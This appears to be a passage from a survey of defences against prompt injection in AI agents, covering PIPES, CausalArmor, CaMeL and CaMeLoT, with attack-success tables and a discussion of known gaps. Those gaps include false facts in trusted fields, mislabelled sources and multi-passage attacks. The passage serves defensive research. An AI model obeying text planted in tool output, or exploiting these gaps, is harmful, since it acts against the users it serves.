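Screening leaves the model unchanged and restricts what reaches it or what it may do. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) describes a screen that can catch misleading text even if the text contains no instruction. In its example, a user asks an agent to order from the highest-rated restaurant on a delivery platform. The platform sets the ratings, and each restaurant writes its own descriptive tags. If a restaurant states a false rating in its tags and the agent believes it, the agent orders from the wrong restaurant while trying to do what the user asked. A reviewer who checks only whether the order fits the request would miss the error.

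PIPES first divides a tool's response into units, such as the fields of a listing or the emails in an inbox. Each unit has a description of who controls its text and what the text should contain. Fields in a fixed format, such as numerical ratings, go through a mechanical check and then serve as a reference. A language model checks the free text for content that does not belong in its unit or that contradicts a more trusted source. In the experiments, PIPES deleted every unit with either fault before the agent could read it.

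For emails and web pages, the expected content depends on the task. If the agent opened an inbox to find a verification code from GitHub, the expected content is a code, and PIPES checks whether the authenticated sender is GitHub.

Deleting a passage gives it a likelihood ratio of 1 on every question, while text that isn't deleted keeps its full influence. The field descriptions serve much the same purpose as AuthorityFlow's rule about which facts a span of text may establish.

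Kariyappa and colleagues compared PIPES with three other defences. One uses a language model to review each proposed action. PromptArmor removes planted instructions from tool responses, and DRIFT does this too but adds a restrictive plan and a check on actions. In each case, an attacking model could revise its text up to ten times, using the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. The table averages the results over six sets of tasks.

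| Defence | Gemma 4 31B: attacks succeed | Gemma 4 31B: ordinary performance | GPT-5.6 Luna: attacks succeed | GPT-5.6 Luna: ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 90.6% | 21.6% | 84.0% |
| Action review | 21.0% | 82.5% | 14.8% | 76.2% |
| PromptArmor | 33.7% | 91.2% | 10.7% | 83.6% |
| DRIFT | 11.4% | 83.1% | 7.1% | 79.5% |
| PIPES | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1.1% | 86.5% |

PIPES had the lowest attack success rates and no average loss on ordinary tasks. However, three of the six sets had only 20 attack cases each, and no successes in 20 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Gemma was also the attacking model throughout, so a stronger model might succeed more often. Each attack changed only one part of one response, and Kariyappa and colleagues leave coordinated changes to several parts for future work.

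### CausalArmor and the influence of a passage

CausalArmor waits until the agent proposes an action with serious consequences, such as sending a message or making a payment. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, then measure how much each part of the context supports that action. For a passage X and an action Y,

influence of X = log p(Y | context) − log p(Y | context without X)

Suppose the agent would make a particular payment with probability 0.6. That probability would fall to 0.5 without the user's request and to 0.01 without a fetched page. The request has an influence of log 1.2, or 0.18, and the page log 60, or 4.1. By default, CausalArmor intervenes whenever an untrusted passage has more influence than the user's request.

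A smaller model estimates these probabilities because many commercial models do not expose them. If CausalArmor intervenes, another model removes the instructions from the passage. CausalArmor also substitutes a placeholder for all the reasoning the agent has written since that passage, and the agent chooses its action again. The average attack success rate was 0.29% with this substitution and 1.75% without it. This fits the earlier argument that an agent's own text can preserve a page's influence.

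Kim and colleagues derive a bound on the remaining risk. Over T steps, with M malicious actions available,

p(attack succeeds) ≤ T × M × exp(−(β + γ))

Here β is the smallest margin, in log-probability, by which the agent prefers the right action to a malicious one when the flagged passages are absent. The cleaned passages must increase this margin by at least γ. With ten steps, five malicious actions and β + γ equal to 10, the bound is 0.23%. But the theorem assumes that both margins are positive at every step, and therefore that the cleaning works, which is what an attacker would try to prevent.

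The table shows results on AgentDojo. The ranges cover three types of attack.

| Agent's model | Ordinary tasks, undefended | Ordinary tasks, CausalArmor | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CausalArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6% | 56.3% | 7.1–32.5% | 0.4–0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.4% | 82.5% | 2.3–19.0% | 0–0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8% | 86.6% | 5.1–8.9% | 0–0.1% |

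Two of the three models lost 6 to 7 percentage points on ordinary tasks, although Kim and colleagues describe performance as close to that of an undefended agent. These tasks took only 22 to 30% longer, whereas with DRIFT they took about five times as long.

Removing one passage at a time can also miss influence when two passages support the same action, because removing either leaves the other in place. Kim and colleagues found that attacks spread over several turns usually still had one decisive passage. They suggest that future versions could test groups of passages together.

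### CaMeL and plans from trusted text

Even with screening, a single model reads both the request and the surrounding text. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates the two jobs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
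2. An interpreter runs the program. If a step requires reading untrusted text, the interpreter calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value such as an email address.
3. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, showing where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines these records and allows or blocks the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a message channel and tell him when a meeting starts. The privileged model writes the program before any model reads the messages, so a planted sentence cannot add a payment to it. The sentence could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. The interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted source, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the message.

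The causal graph implies that the page is no evidence about the user's aim, and this design enforces that. The protection does not depend on how well the model recognises sources.

CaMeL's guarantee covers the choice of actions much better than the text that the user sees. With the supplier's page, the program would fetch the page, ask the quarantined model to summarize it and show the user the result. The planted sentences could not make the agent place an order, but the quarantined model reads them and might still write a summary that recommends the supplier.

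Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, and it completed 49. They compared CaMeL with their own extension rather than with an undefended agent, so the figure does not show how many failures the defence caused. In 22 tasks, both systems allowed a plan that did not do what the user wanted, which a stronger planning model might fix. In 17 others, both blocked the plan although no attacker was present.

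### Tracking information through a plan

The extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before running any of it. It converts the program into a map of possible execution paths and tests each path against rules. For example, a security team might require approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes the problem to the privileged model, which can rewrite the program.

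CaMeLoT also gives each value a level of trust, and a value calculated from several others takes the lowest of their levels. In one test, it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. However, Nikolaou and colleagues had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL could not easily express. Some checks must wait until the program runs because they depend on facts such as who can open a shared file.

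The strength of such checks depends on the programming language. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that strong guarantees about information flow are difficult in Python because too much can change while a program runs. CaMeLoT reduces the problem by analysing only the subset of Python that CaMeL accepts.

Kariyappa and colleagues review several related designs. Fides (2025) enforces confidentiality and integrity labels. Prompt Flow Integrity (2025) isolates untrusted text and checks the sources of data that reaches sensitive tools. Type-directed privilege separation and Untrusted Content Masking (both 2026) let only restricted types of value leave the untrusted part of the system. If a web page can pass on only a rating from one to five, its author can choose among only five messages, however long the page is. The restriction works somewhat like the cap on one author's influence, though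 the rating may still be false.

### False facts in a permitted channel

Suppose the supplier's page lists a delivery time of two weeks when the true figure is six weeks. The claim is in the expected place and from the expected source. PIPES would let it through unless a more trusted source contradicted it, a limitation Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge. CaMeL would record that the figure came from the page but could still show it to the user. Separate embeddings would correctly mark the figure as data, and the agent is supposed to use that data.

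CausalArmor might flag the supplier's false claim about delivery time if it strongly influenced an order. But its cleaning model removes instructions and keeps facts relevant to the request, so the claim would probably remain. So even if the system fully protects the task, an agent still has to estimate the supplier's reliability and look for independent evidence.

### Delegated steps

These defences also make legitimate delegation harder. If a user asks an agent to follow the installation steps in a file, CaMeL's privileged model cannot read the file and so cannot plan the steps. Letting it read the file would remove the guarantee. A policy that rejects any payment amount from an untrusted source would also block payment of a genuine invoice.

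CausalArmor may flag the file because it influences each step more than the user's short request does. The outcome then depends on whether the cleaning model keeps the steps the user authorised. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the user asked the agent to follow a landlord's notice, which contained a rent increase and a planted instruction. After CausalArmor cleaned the notice and removed earlier reasoning, the agent dealt with the rent and did not follow the planted instruction. This result is encouraging, but one example does not show how often the method keeps the steps a user has authorised.

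With Provenance-Aware Transformers, the application could label the file as trusted. That label would also cover anything an attacker had added to the file, and it could not allow the file to direct the installation while forbidding it to authorise a payment. CaMeL's policies are more flexible because an operator can write a rule that accepts a value from a given source for a given tool, but someone has to anticipate the need for that rule.

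### Labels that the application gets wrong

All these defences depend on the application's labels for sources, which can be wrong for pasted articles and calendar entries. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that a calendar event's description may be trustworthy if the user wrote it but not if somebody else did, and that the author is generally unknown when the agent makes its plan. CaMeLoT treats such uncertain values as untrusted, which is safe but may block harmless plans.

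The designs differ more in how they treat summaries. Provenance-Aware Transformers label the model's own output separately and exempt it from the attention penalty, so a note the model wrote about a hostile page would escape the penalty when the model read it later. In CaMeLoT, a value derived from the page keeps the page's low level of trust through any number of steps. But trust can only fall, so an agent that combines many sources will end up with mostly untrusted values and more blocked actions.

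Strong enforcement may also make a wrong label more harmful. The trained Llama model was much easier to attack than the original when its attention penalty was removed. A planted instruction that the application mistakenly labelled as trusted would also avoid the penalty. Zhang and colleagues did not test wrong labels, so the size of any added harm is unknown.

### Attack rates on current models

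Tests with fixed attacks have generally overstated how well defences withstand attackers who adapt. Results also vary widely between tests when there is no defence. Kim and colleagues found that fixed attacks on an undefended Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 5 to 9% of the time on AgentDojo, compared with 89% on DoomArena, where an attacking model read the conversation and could change or delete the agent's data. The attacker's greater access probably explains part of the difference. CausalArmor reduced the DoomArena rate to 3.7%, while performance on ordinary tasks fell from 73.6% to 71.0%.

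Newer models can also differ greatly from one another on the same test. In Kariyappa and colleagues' experiments, undefended GPT-5.6 Luna had an average attack rate of 21.6%, about a quarter of Gemma's. Luna's rate ranged from 0% on shopping tasks to 39% on travel bookings, so the average is a poor predictor of the rate for any particular use.

Developers publish their own injection test results in the system cards for new models, but those figures are hard to compare with these results or with each other. For example, OpenAI's reported improvement for GPT-5.6 concerned direct injection, while Luna's 21.6% concerns tool responses that an outsider had altered. A card may also describe either the model alone or the complete product with its filters, and their rates can be very different.

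Attack success rates also depend on the number of attempts. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 9.6% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. Kariyappa and colleagues count a case as a success if any of ten attempts works, so a developer who reports single attempts would show a much lower rate for the same model. A comparison should also include the model's success rate on ordinary tasks under the same settings, because a model that ignored all tool output would have an attack success rate of zero.
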